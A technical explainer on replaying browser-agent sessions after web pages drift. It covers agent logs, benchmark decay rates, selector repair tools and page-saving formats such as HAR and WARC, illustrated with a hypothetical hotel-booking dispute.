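# Replaying browser agent sessions after the web pages have changed

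## What does it mean to replay a browser agent's session?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser by opening addresses, scrolling, clicking and typing. People use such agents to search, fill in forms, shop and manage accounts. Replaying a session means recreating its pages, its actions, or both. Developers do this to find out why a run failed, and researchers do it to test several agents on the same material. A customer or an auditor may do it to learn what an agent did on someone's behalf. Replay is difficult for all of them because the agent's operator controls the agent and its log, but the pages usually belong to other people, who change them without notice. "Drift" means any such change since the recording, whether in content, layout, code or workflow.

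Suppose a user tells a browser agent to book a refundable hotel room for under $150, and the agent reports that it has done so. Some weeks later the user tries to cancel and learns that the booking is non-refundable. By then the hotel has changed the room page on its site. The user blames the agent, and the agent's vendor blames the hotel. To settle the dispute, they need to know what the page showed when the agent clicked.

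### The agent's loop and its log

A browser agent works in a loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes with the following notation. At step t, the web environment is in state sₜ. The agent receives a partial observation of that state, oₜ = O(sₜ), and chooses an action aₜ based on the observation and its goal. The browser applies the action, the state becomes sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop.

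An agent usually observes a page as structured text, a screenshot, or both. The structured text is either the DOM (the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code) or the accessibility tree, a simplified version that gives each element's role and name and that screen readers also use. To act on an element, some agents refer to it by an identifier, while others give a pair of screen coordinates. This difference matters for replay because a click on coordinates lands on whatever is at that position when the session is replayed.

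A program called the harness connects the language model to the browser. It carries out the model's decisions on the page and returns the results. In *WebFovea* (2026), an agent that works from images alone, the model receives the task and its rules, the text of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five most recent screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note on how the last action went. "What the agent saw" therefore means what the harness passed to the model, which is less than the browser held and can differ from it. For example, when the *WebChallenger* (2026) agent works on local copies of Reddit or GitLab, the harness replaces the local addresses with the real ones in all text that goes to the model, because models otherwise tended to navigate to the real site.

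How much of this survives depends on the log. Browser Use, an open-source framework for building browser agents, returns a history object after each run. Browser Use's *Output Format* lists what a developer can get from it: the visited addresses, screenshots, actions with their parameters, extracted text, errors, and the model's outputs and reasoning. The list doesn't include the page's code or the server's responses. The interaction history in *WebChallenger* contains less. It records actions, such as "Clicked" followed by the element's name, along with the page's name and address, a summary written by the model, and the model's reason for acting. It omits actions that raised an error. In the hotel case, such a log might contain "Clicked Reserve" beneath a summary calling the room refundable, but that summary is the agent's own reading of the page, which the user disputes.

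A screenshot is better evidence if we know which moment it shows. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that examines recorded runs of computer-using agents, requires a declaration for each dataset stating whether screenshot i shows the screen before or after action i. In the hotel example, being off by one screenshot would confuse the room page and its cancellation terms with whatever came after the click. Accessibility trees could fill some gaps, but only where the recording platform kept them.

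People who run both the agent and the websites can keep much fuller records. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 imitation websites whose servers log every request in a session and store each session's changes in a separate layer. The hotel's customer has no such access. Even when researchers own the servers, recordings can go out of date. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues validated their automatic graders, they set aside 67 of 369 recorded human demonstrations because the site, the data or the task had changed since the recording.

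### How a page comes about

A log misses so much because of how browsers build pages. A browser builds a page anew on each visit. It sends an HTTP request to the address, and the server replies with a document in HTML, the language that sets out a page's text and structure. That document refers to other files (stylesheets, fonts, images, scripts), which the browser also requests. The scripts then run in the browser, where they can request more data and use it to rewrite the page.

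The HTML document that a browser loads first is a small part of a web page. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, a survey of millions of websites with data from July 2025, found that the median page makes 77 requests on a desktop computer and 72 on a phone. Nearly all pages (98.1%) request at least one JavaScript file. The median desktop home page has 22 KB of HTML and 697 KB of JavaScript, so saving only the HTML leaves out most of the code that produces what a visitor sees. Some requests go to third parties that supply advertisements, visitor statistics or social media widgets, so the site's owner does not control everything on the page.

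The server usually draws on a database. On a hotel site, the database would hold the free rooms, rates and cancellation terms, and the server would query it to write each reply. The reply can also depend on cookies, small pieces of data that a server gives to a browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. The server uses them to recognize a logged-in customer or a half-finished booking. Agents rely on this state persisting between steps. Cloudflare's browser tools, for instance, keep a remote browser open between an agent's steps, with its tabs, cookies and logins, and by default they keep an idle browser open for up to ten minutes. The log of the session may last for years after the browser state that its clicks depended on is gone.

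### Why the clicks do not determine what the agent saw

We can extend the notation from the agent's loop to sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ), where eₜ is everything that reaches the page from outside at step t: the server's responses, the time on the clock, random numbers, and the order in which files arrive. A list of clicks gives the actions a₁, a₂ and so on, but not the starting state or any of the eₜ, so two sessions with identical actions can pass through quite different pages.

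For *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) needed to bring a fresh browser session to the same point as an earlier run on WorkArena, a set of test tasks on the business software platform ServiceNow. They repeated the recorded actions up to that step and compared the page's code with the code they had saved. The raw code never matched, so they had to remove differences that did not matter before deciding whether two pages were equivalent. Their list of rules for this has 90 numbered entries, plus a clean-up of blank space, and covers session tokens, server times, the user's name, automatically generated identifiers and much else.

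Some of those rules delete table rows, dates and the prices shown beside catalog options. Whether a replay has reached the "same" page depends on what the replay is for. Enomoto and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent was at the same point in a task, so deleting these details was reasonable. The hotel dispute is about the price and the terms, and a comparison that ignores them would treat a refundable and a non-refundable offer as the same page.

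Saving every response would remove the largest source of difference, but not every source. Browsers run many pieces of script only when an event occurs, and *RepliCore* (2026) notes that their timing may vary with the browser, the rendering load and other events. A script that normally finishes before a screenshot may sometimes finish after it.

Pages also change while the model chooses an action, which often takes several seconds. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent means to click, so the click opens the advertisement. They define the fault as a change in what an action is bound to, meaning the concrete element or value it refers to in a given state. This happens when the page changes after the agent observes it but before the agent clicks. They tested ten popular open-source agents and found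 the fault was widespread.

In one of their cases, which resembles the hotel dispute, a price refreshes while the button that confirms the purchase stays where it was. The agent in the invented dispute might have read an offer with free cancellation, spent four seconds deciding, and clicked the same button after the offer had changed to one without free cancellation. A screenshot from before the click would then be genuine and the log entry correct, but the booking would still be non-refundable. "What the page showed when the agent clicked" can refer to the moment when the agent looked or the moment when the click arrived, and a record of only the first doesn't show what was on the page at the second.

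### Four things called replay

People use the word "replay" for at least four activities, which answer different questions and need different records.

The simplest way to replay a session is to look through the saved record without running anything again. A person pages through the screenshots, actions and model outputs to see what the recorder captured. Playwright, a browser automation tool, can save a record of this kind for an agent, with the tool calls, the responses to them and what the browser looked like. This method can only show what was saved. If a hotel's cancellation terms are legible in a screenshot, that may be all the user needs to show what the agent had in front of it, but the screenshot won't help if the terms were below its edge or behind a "Rate details" link that the agent never opened.

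A live rerun repeats the recorded actions, or the task, on the website as it is now. It shows whether the procedure still works and what the site currently displays. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes "Run it again" as "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Repeating the actions requires a record detailed enough to find each button and field again, while the original instruction may be enough to repeat the task. Either way, the browser needs a suitable login if the site asks for one. Browser Use offers a version in which an agent writes a script on its first run and later runs reuse it. In the documentation's example, the script collects the top five stories from Hacker News, sends a new request each time, and stores the time of the request and a fingerprint of the response. If the site has changed and the script breaks, the agent repairs it. This works well for a daily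 report, which needs fresh data, but it is of little help to the hotel's customer, who would see the site's current terms.

In recorded replay, a browser loads the pages again but gets its responses from a saved record instead of the live site. Repeating the agent's original actions in this browser can show what the page looked like at each step and how it reacted, given what the server sent at the time. The record has to include the network requests and responses, and the actions in order. Times, browser version and window size also help reproduce the original page. Unlike a screenshot, the replayed page works to some extent. Someone examining the hotel booking could scroll down to the terms, or open "Rate details" if the text behind it had arrived with the original page. How far the result can be trusted depends on its fidelity, which means how closely the replayed page matches what the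 agent was originally shown. Checking fidelity requires an independent trace of the original, such as a screenshot.

The last activity lets an agent act afresh on recorded pages, to find out what a newer model, or the same one with a corrected instruction, would do there. *Weblica* (2026) uses this method to train agents. Its recorder captures all HTTP traffic from a browsing session, and an agent then works on the saved responses with the network cut off. This requires a fuller recording than repeating the old actions does, because a new agent may take an off-path action, one that needs a response nobody recorded. The same problem arises outside browsers. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, notes that a fixed list of saved answers is insufficient once an agent asks different questions.

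In the hotel dispute, suppose the saved traffic includes the room page, and twenty new runs of the same agent all book the non-refundable rate from it. That would suggest that the agent tends to misread this page, or that the page is easy to misread. It would not show what the page contained on the day of the booking, because every new run starts from the saved page.

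## How soon does a recorded session stop working on the live site?

How long a recorded session keeps working on the live site depends on the site, on how the log identifies each button, and on what counts as working. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) had to repair 18 of 542 recorded tasks within three months. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks that were about two years old and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recording. These figures leave out replays that run to the end but click the wrong button, or click the right button on a page whose terms have changed.

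### How a recorded click goes wrong

The log of a click has to identify what the agent clicked. It can do this with screen coordinates, a selector or the visible text, and each of these fails differently.

Coordinates fail when the layout moves, for example when a hotel adds a banner that pushes its list of rooms down the page. The browser usually reports no error when a click lands on the wrong thing, because it accepts clicks anywhere on a page. Coordinates also depend on the size of the image they refer to. In *WebFovea*, the model's interface shrank screenshots from 1920×1080 pixels to about 1440×810 before passing them to the model, but the harness treated the model's coordinates as full-size. Every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates, and on one real page three clicks missed their targets by 122 to 189 pixels. A log that gives coordinates without the image size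 can cause the same error even when the page has not changed.

A selector is an expression that picks out an element by its attributes or its place in the page's code. If a selector matches nothing, the replay stops, and the person running it knows where. Matching the wrong element is worse. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of a selector for the link in the second item of a site's top bar. That link started a phone call on the old version of the site, but the same selector returns a "Support" button on the new one. An automated test fails some steps after this click, once it has left its intended path, and a developer has to trace back to find where it went wrong.

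Finding a button by its visible text still works after a redesign that only moves the button, but it fails when the site renames "Reserve" to "Book now" or shows the page in another language. The same text may also match several elements. When the *WebFovea* agent looked up short labels to check a value, one label matched 124 elements. On a hotel page with a "Reserve" button beside every rate, the word "Reserve" does not identify which rate the agent chose.

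Even when a replay can find every element, it can fail because the workflow has gained or lost a step. If the site adds a cookie banner or merges two forms into one, each later action runs one step too early or too late. Some workflows also depend on the date, so a replay can fail even if the site has not changed. For example, if an agent clicked "next month" twice in June to reach August, repeating those clicks in August leads to October.

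### WaRR, an early recorder

Developers worked on these problems long before language models operated browsers. *WaRR* (Andrica and Candea, 2011) describes a recorder built into the Chrome browser and a separate replayer, designed so that users could send developers the exact steps that led to a bug. The recorder logs clicks, drags and keystrokes. Each entry contains the action type, an XPath expression (a kind of selector) for the element, details such as the key pressed, and the time since the previous action. For a click, it also includes the position in the window as a backup.

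In their sample log, a user editing a page in Google Sites clicks an element with the identifier "start", types "Hello world!" one key at a time, and clicks an element whose text is "Save". The log uses identifiers, visible text and coordinates.

Replaying such logs was harder than recording them. Gmail, for example, gave its elements new identifiers every time it loaded, so a recorded expression could fail on the next visit even without a redesign. WaRR's replayer first tries the expression as recorded. If nothing matches, it simplifies the expression step by step, removing attributes such as the identifier, keeping only certain attributes such as the name, or cutting off the start of the path. For example, `//td/div[@id="id1"]`, which matches a block with that identifier directly inside a table cell, can become `//div[@id="id1"]`, which matches such a block anywhere on the page. Replay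 can then work even if the rest of the page changes a great deal, as long as some properties close to the element stay the same. Simplifying makes the replay stop less often, but each simplification may also let more elements match, which raises the risk of clicking the wrong one.

Some replays fail because the recording was incomplete. Andrica and Candea compared the recorder WaRR with Selenium IDE, which was widely used at the time, on four tasks in Google Sites, Gmail, Yahoo and Google Docs. WaRR captured every user action in all four tasks, while Selenium IDE did so only for the Yahoo login.

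WaRR's main limit is that it records the user's actions but not the server's responses. Andrica and Candea say that developers also need server records for bugs that appear only when the whole application is in a particular state. They add that a page's scripts may take more or less time during replay than they did originally.

### How many recordings break

The figure of 47% comes from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, each with a recorded sequence of correct actions. To build Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that tests agents on live sites, Xue and colleagues drew 650 of these tasks at random and checked whether each was still usable. They called a task invalid if nobody could carry it out any longer, because the site's structure had changed, a necessary feature had gone or the task itself was out of date. The 47% includes both invalid tasks and tasks whose recorded actions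 no longer matched the site, so we can't work out from it how many tasks an agent could still have completed by a new route.

Pan and colleagues had examined tasks from the same collection a year earlier and found a smaller share out of date. They left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, selected 780 of the others and found that 96 (12%) no longer applied to the live sites. They dropped another 142 because the instructions were ambiguous or it was hard to define the steps that any solution must include. They re-recorded the remaining 542.

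Pan and colleagues then followed these 542 tasks for three months. Seven expired and the recorded actions for another eleven changed, for a total of 18 tasks (3.3%). If tasks kept breaking at that rate, about 13% would break in a year and 24% in two years, roughly half of what Xue and colleagues found. A lower rate is to be expected, because the tasks contained no fixed dates and Pan and colleagues had just confirmed that they worked. Their replay software also searches for a matching element using several recorded properties, so it may work around small page changes without reporting them. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only 18 cases.

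Repairing a task took about half as much human work as annotating it originally. To reduce repairs, Pan and colleagues judge an agent's progress by the URLs it reaches wherever they can, because a new layout can break a selector without changing the URL.

Estimates also vary because people disagree about what counts as broken. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and compared how teams had used it. More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. The company Convergence removed 3 tasks (0.5%) before testing its agent, Skyvern removed 8, and Browser Use removed 55 (9%) that it called impossible. OpenAI removed an unknown number. Some of the difference may be due to when each team ran its tests, but Akkil and colleagues consider many of the 55 "impossible" tasks merely difficult.

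Teams also rewrote tasks. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. The developers of the Agent-E agent added eight months to the old dates. Moving a date can change a task's difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues instead calculate the dates when the test starts, so the stay in one of their hotel tasks always begins 20 days later.

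A rerun can fail even if the site has not changed since the recording. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's location, that Amazon adapts its language, and that visitors in the European Union may have to answer a cookie notice first. Sites may also block automated visitors. *WebFovea* reports that 16 sites were unreachable from its author's network when he worked through 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a 2026 benchmark on live websites. Those sites may have been reachable from elsewhere, so we should not count them as dead.

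*PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) uses replay as a routine test for drift. Its benchmark has 2,524 queries on 317 websites, and each query belongs to a template that has several recorded browsing sessions. Before each round of evaluation, a program repeats the recorded actions on the live site without using a language model, which keeps the cost low. If at least three replays reach the page where the original session ended, the query stays in the benchmark. Otherwise, a language model receives the full task, including the correct target, and tries to complete it by another route. If the model also fails, the researchers try to give the query a new target, such as a product that is still on sale, and exclude the query if they can't. They publish each revised version of the benchmark with a date and a list of the excluded queries.

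Unlike the 47% figure, this procedure distinguishes a broken recording from an impossible task. However, it only tests whether the route still leads to the same page, so a hotel's room page could pass even if its cancellation terms were entirely new.

Live sites also vary from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times with two models, using settings that made the models' output as predictable as possible. The standard deviation of the success rates was at most 1.4 percentage points in any setting, and they attribute it mainly to the live web. This figure measures variation in how often agents succeed, so it is little help in estimating how long a recorded click keeps working. But it suggests that a difference of one or two percentage points between live reruns is weak evidence that the sites have drifted.

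### Pages that still work but have different contents

Of the 100 public tasks in *WebFovea*, 13 had reference answers that did not match the live site. Some sites had updated their data. Other answers used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20, so site changes explain at most 13 of the mismatches. On these tasks, an agent could navigate correctly and read the page accurately but still not match the reference answer. *WebFovea* recommends storing each reference answer with a timestamped screenshot of the evidence, which would let later readers check whether the answer was right at the time.

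Changes of this kind can far outnumber outright failures. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measured them for online tools that agents call directly rather than through a web page. Its refresh step repeated 246 recorded sequences of calls on the live servers. Of the calls that completed, 33% gave an identical result and 67% gave a different one. Only 0.4% failed because of an identifiable break, such as a changed data format, so checking only for errors would have missed nearly all the changes. Tools for software developers reproduced 90% of their results, while scholarly and government sources that rank search results reproduced only 19–25%. These percentages do not carry over to web pages.

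On the web at large, a status code doesn't always show whether a page still exists. The code 200, or "200 OK", means that the request succeeded, but the server may have returned only an error message, a substitute page or an advertisement on an abandoned address. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examined web addresses that earlier texts had cited as sources. Going by status codes alone, 11.8% were dead. With those misleading replies included, 16.0% no longer served the cited content.

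The same work shows that drift is easy to overestimate. Among replies with status 200, 274 pages appeared to have changed since they were cited, but 217 of those replies (79%) were not usable content. Of these, 96 were error, substitute or parked pages, 73 were pages that blocked or challenged the visitor, and 48 were empty shells or partial pages. A program that compares a hotel's old page with today's reply could similarly report new booking terms when it has only received a page asking it to prove that it is human.

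Over longer periods, many pages disappear. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. According to Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), its Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the otherwise inaccessible pages, so the hotel's customer cannot count on finding the old room page there.

### Letting the agent find a new route

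A live rerun can also give an agent the original task and let it work out the clicks again. This avoids broken selectors, but the agent has to cope with the redesign. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how well agents do this on three purpose-built websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. The articles and products stay the same across versions, so any difference in success comes from the interface. Pairing each of 231 goals with all six versions makes 1,386 tasks. *TimeWarp* uses 768 of them for training agents and the rest for testing them.

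The versions differ in workflow as well as appearance. Some older versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop interrupts the agent with pop-up ads. People completed about 97% of the tasks overall.

Agents did much worse, and their results depended on how they observed the page. The clearest comparison uses one model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, which reads both text and images. When it received the page's code, its success rate ranged from 20.4% on its worst version to 27.8% on its best, a gap of 7.4 points. The gap was 8.1 points with the accessibility tree and 18.8 points (2.6% to 21.4%) with screenshots that had labels drawn on the clickable elements. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying code.

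The results for other models are less clear. For Gemma-3 12B, the gap was 7.4 points with labeled screenshots, hardly more than the 7.2 points with page code. Qwen-3 VL 8B had a gap of only one point with plain screenshots, because it almost never succeeded with them. Vision-based agents may well be more sensitive to redesigns, but how much more varies a lot between models.

Training a text-based agent on one version of a site can make it worse at handling later versions. Ishmam and Marino trained a text model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version of the three sites. Its success rate rose from 22.0% to 23.0% on that version but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on the fifth, which represents today's web design. When they trained the same model on five versions with their own method, it reached 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen.

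These are all small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the scores don't measure how much performance the strongest current agents lose after a redesign. The interfaces also span decades of web design, a much larger change than most sites go through in the months between a recording and its rerun.

### Replays that repair themselves

It takes less work to keep the recorded steps and repair only the ones that break. Software testers have developed tools for this over many years. According to *Erratum* (2021), a repair tool starts with the broken selector, the last version of the page on which it worked, and the new version. WATER, an earlier tool, compares the original element with every element on the new page and returns the most similar one, based on properties such as path, class and tag.

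The general method gives each candidate c on the new page a score: S(c) = w₁s₁(t, c) + w₂s₂(t, c) + … + wₙsₙ(t, c). Here t is the original target, each s measures how similar t and c are in one property, and each w is the weight of that property. The tool clicks the candidate with the highest score. If a hotel changes a button's text from "Reserve" to "Book now" but keeps its position and class, the button may still score highest.

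*Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) reports that one of these tools, COLOR, finds the right element with 77% to 93% accuracy. If a replay needed five repairs and each succeeded independently at those rates, all five would be correct 27% to 70% of the time. Erratum, which compares the whole tree of elements instead of one element at a time, repaired selectors with 67% better accuracy than WATER.

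Repair also works better when the tool is run after each small change to a site instead of after many changes have built up. A session that a company reruns every week is therefore easier to repair than a two-year-old log. Tools that compare images can handle most changes that affect only the code, but they tend to fail when the content, language or appearance changes. They also miss elements that appear only after an interaction, such as the entries in a drop-down menu.

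Similarity can also help catch the silent error from the top-bar example, where an old selector returned the "Support" button. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* proposes using Similo, another similarity-based tool, to check whether a different element on the new page fits the original target better. A cache would store a description of each element and update it as the site changes. Updating the descriptions suits a company that wants its automation to keep running, but anyone who may need the session as evidence should also keep the original descriptions and a record of every repair.

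In the hotel dispute, suppose the old page had one "Reserve" button and the new page has two, one for a refundable rate and one for a cheaper non-refundable rate. The repair tool picks the button most like the old one in position, class and text, and the replay arrives at a non-refundable booking form. Every step of the replay worked, but it shows only the hotel's current terms, so the result fits equally well whether the agent ignored the terms on the original page or the hotel changed them afterwards.

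## What does each way of saving a page keep and lose?

A live rerun shows the hotel's current terms, so settling the dispute depends on what someone saved on the day of the booking. The options range from a picture of the page to a recording of everything the browser's program did. Fuller records are generally larger and harder to open. A screenshot is still stronger evidence of what was visible than a much larger recording of network traffic.

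### Screenshots and video

A screenshot stores the color of each pixel in an image. Anyone can open it without the old site or browser. The web archiving crawler crocoite saves a full-page screenshot along with the network data, in case future browsers cannot display the stored HTML.

On the hotel site, a full-page screenshot would include cancellation terms that were below the edge of the browser window. If the agent never scrolled down, the screenshot could show more than the agent saw. It makes sense to save an image of the window too and label both, so that there is evidence of what the agent had in front of it as well as what it could have found.

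Video covers the time between screenshots. According to Playwright's *Trace viewer*, a recording can include a screencast, which the viewer displays as a film strip. In the hotel case, this might show the price changing during the four seconds the model took to respond, if the recorder captured a frame at the right time.

Images and video store the page's text as pixels, so searching it requires character recognition. They also don't show where a link leads or which rate a "Reserve" button would submit.

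### Page snapshots: MHTML and SingleFile

To make a page snapshot, the browser or an extension saves the current DOM as HTML, including any changes scripts have made since the page loaded, along with the images, stylesheets and fonts. MHTML stores each file as a separate part labeled with its original address, using the same format as an email with attachments. Chrome can save and open MHTML files but does not run scripts in them. SingleFile, a free browser extension, embeds the images and stylesheets in one ordinary HTML file that any modern browser can open. By default, it leaves out the page's scripts.

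Someone examining the booking could scroll through a snapshot of the room page, search its text and check where each link led. The snapshot would also contain the text behind "Rate details", unless the site fetches that text only when a visitor opens the panel.

A page saved with SingleFile can support some interaction. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) saved 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms this way to compare several methods of finding accessibility problems. They assigned a separate agent to each of 40 accessibility requirements, and the agents could press keys and operate controls on the saved pages. The agents found nine of ten keyboard problems missed by both a rule-based checker and a model that could not interact with the page.

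Mishra and colleagues warn, however, that such a copy may not reproduce the original service's authentication, remote requests, timers or state transitions. On a copy of the hotel page, the user's name might still appear in the corner, but the user would not actually be logged in. Choosing other dates would not fetch a new price, a countdown on a special offer might stop, and "Reserve" would not lead to a payment page. Some of the problems they wanted to detect depended on such behavior. They marked those cases, kept them in the main analysis and separately checked the results without them.

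They also lost data by saving pages too late. One publisher's site had changed between the original accessibility audit and the SingleFile capture, and the old versions were unavailable, so they had to drop 44 of their 294 test records. A snapshot the hotel's customer makes after the dispute begins would have the same problem.

For an agent session, a snapshot is most useful when it is tied to an action. Playwright can save DOM snapshots before and after each action, along with logs of the actions and network traffic. It takes the "before" snapshot after the model decides what to do, so that snapshot can show a change that happened after the screenshot sent to the model.

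### Logs of page changes: rrweb

Saving a complete snapshot many times per second would take a lot of space. rrweb (short for "record and replay the web"), an open-source JavaScript library, saves one full copy of the DOM and then only the changes. It numbers every element in the copy. When the browser notifies it of a change to the DOM, it writes an entry such as "the text of element 212 is now this" or "element 340 has gone". It also logs scrolling, mouse movements, clicks and typing. Each entry has a timestamp in milliseconds.

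A player replays the log by rebuilding the first copy and applying the changes in order. It can stop at any point and show the page as it stood then. Suppose the log of the hotel session shows the text "Free cancellation" changing to "Non-refundable" at 14:05:12.300, 0.8 seconds before the click on "Reserve" at 14:05:13.100. A pair of screenshots could easily miss this.

The rrweb player steps through the states the page reached and does not run the site's own scripts, so it cannot open a panel that the agent left closed unless the text was already in the DOM. The log also omits the server's responses and the data the browser sent. By default, rrweb stores the addresses of images rather than the images themselves, so a replay shows whatever those addresses return today. Recording drawings on a canvas element (an area that scripts paint directly) requires a separate setting. Frames from another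 site, which often contain payment forms, need their own copy of the recorder. Many site owners also set rrweb to mask what visitors type, for privacy.

### HAR files

A HAR file records the traffic between the browser and servers instead of the page itself. Browser developers designed HAR for finding out why pages load slowly. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) began to standardize it, in a draft that describes a format for exporting "detailed performance data about web pages". The working group abandoned the draft without publishing it, and the draft has a notice at the top warning against its use. Browsers use the format anyway. Chrome exports version 1.2, which *HAR 1.2 released* (Odvarko, 2010) announced to the format's mailing list.

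A HAR file is a single JSON document, structured text made of names and values. Its main part is a list with one entry for each request. Each entry contains the address, the method (such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form), the headers and cookies of the request and response, and the time the request began. The submitted form data and the response body are optional.

The timing information is very detailed. For each request, in milliseconds:

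time = blocked + dns + connect + send + wait + receive

Here "blocked" is the time spent in a queue, "dns" is the time taken to look up the server's numeric address, and "wait" is the time until the server starts to reply. A value of −1 means that a stage did not apply, so the sum skips it. We could use these figures to estimate when the hotel's new price reached the browser and compare that with the time of the click.

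A HAR file stores bodies less exactly. The browser decompresses text and converts it to UTF-8 before saving it, so the file may not contain the same bytes that the server sent. Images must be stored as base64, which represents binary data as text and makes it about a third longer. *data on disk*, which compares formats for an archiving project, calls HAR's encoding very inefficient and notes that it repeats much of the metadata.

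HAR has no standard field for WebSocket messages. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the server and page can send each other messages at any time, and sites use it for things like live prices. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, saves the time and content of each message in a custom field, `_webSocketMessages`. The HAR draft allows custom fields whose names start with an underscore but requires other programs to ignore them. A replay tool may therefore drop the messages even though they are in the file.

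People often send HAR files to technical support. This can expose their accounts, because anyone with a valid session cookie may be able to act as the logged-in user. Chromium's default export therefore now leaves out the Cookie, Set-Cookie and Authorization headers, and users must enable a setting before they can export a HAR "with sensitive data". According to Posit's *Capturing a HAR file*, this applies to Chromium-based browsers above version 130, and support staff often need the missing headers.

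The cleaned file is less useful for replay because it no longer shows which session each request belonged to. It may still be unsafe to share. Chromium's code removes cookies and those headers but not the submitted form data, so an export from the hotel booking could still contain the guest's name and card number.

### WARC files

Libraries and archives developed the WARC format to keep web pages for decades. The Internet Archive had stored its pages since 1996 in a simpler format, ARC. The International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), whose members include the Internet Archive and many national libraries, wanted to store more than ARC allowed, such as notes about duplicates and the requests made for pages. IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0* describes the first version. The current version, 1.1, is described in *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017), from the International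 Organization for Standardization (ISO).

A WARC file is a series of records, one after another. Each record has a header made of named fields, then a blank line, then a block of content. This is a short record for the hotel's room page, assuming that the server sent a non-refundable offer:

```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: response
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:5c1f6a52-0d0e-4b7e-9a35-2f4e8c7b1d90>
WARC-Concurrent-To: <urn:uuid:b7a90c13-6e2d-4f58-8c41-93d05ea7f216>
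WARC-Date: 2026-06-03T14:05:09.412Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://hotel.example/rooms/204
WARC-IP-Address: 192.0.2.17
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha1:K5QXE3DPNZ2GK4TTMFZWK3TUNFXW4YLM
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=response
Content-Length: 111

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
Content-Length: 47

<p>Room 204, $142 per night, non-refundable</p>
```

The identifiers and the digest are made up. The lower part is the HTTP response, with its own headers and the page's HTML. A real room page would be much longer and need dozens more records for its images, scripts and stylesheets.

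Every record must have a type, an identifier, a date and a length. "WARC-Target-URI" is the address the browser requested, and "WARC-IP-Address" is the numeric address of the server that answered. The two "Content-Length" fields differ because the upper one counts the whole block (111 bytes) and the lower one counts only the HTML (47 bytes). If the recorder cut a response short, the "WARC-Truncated" field gives the reason, such as a size limit.

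The date in a WARC record marks when the capture began, and all records from one capture share it. Version 1.0 allowed only whole seconds, while ISO allows up to nine decimal places. We can't tell from the date when the response finished arriving, which matters if the price changed during the agent's four-second pause. An optional separate record can give the total time in milliseconds, but WARC has no equivalent of HAR's breakdown into stages.

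#### Record types

The sample is a "response" record. The "WARC-Concurrent-To" field links it to a "request" record, which contains what the browser sent, including headers, cookies and any form data. When the agent clicked "Reserve", the browser probably sent a POST request with the dates and a code for the chosen rate. That request would show which rate the agent submitted, even if its summary described the room differently.

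"Metadata" records add information about other records, such as the page that linked to an address or how long a download took. "Revisit" records save space when the same content turns up again. IIPC defines four more types. "Warcinfo" describes the software and settings that produced the file, "resource" holds a file without its HTTP headers, "conversion" holds a copy in a newer format, and "continuation" holds the rest of a record too big for one WARC file.

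#### Digests and duplicates

A digest, or hash, is a short value that a program calculates from data. If the data changes, the digest almost certainly changes too. A WARC record can have a block digest, which covers the HTTP headers and the body, and a payload digest, which covers only the body. Payload digests are better for finding duplicates, because the headers usually include the current time and so differ between visits.

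Suppose the agent loads the hotel's logo on five pages. The recorder calculates the payload digest each time, and if it matches the first one, the recorder can write a revisit record, which omits the image but still shows when the browser fetched it again. Another kind of revisit record covers the server reply "304 Not Modified", which means the browser's existing copy is still good.

The room page itself will probably not benefit, because a new session token in the HTML changes the digest even if the price and terms are the same.

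Deduplication creates a risk for anyone who keeps only part of an archive. If the first copy of an image is in Monday's file and the revisit record is in Tuesday's, the image can't be replayed from Tuesday's file alone. IIPC recommends that a revisit record give the identifier of the earlier record, and version 1.1 adds fields for the earlier record's address and date. These fields help to find the missing file, but only if someone kept it. An image may also be missing if the agent's browser had cached it before recording began, because the server may reply "304 Not Modified" instead of sending it again. Clearing the cache but not the cookies before recording avoids this without logging the user out.

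#### How WARC differs from HAR

WARC and HAR files contain much of the same traffic but serve different purposes. HAR is for analyzing how a page loaded, so it includes precise timings, and the content is optional. WARC is for preserving what a server delivered, so a response record should contain the full HTTP response, and the timings are optional. WARC is also more practical for large collections because a program can add a record to the end of the file without rewriting the rest. Each record can also be compressed separately, which lets a program read one without unpacking those before it.

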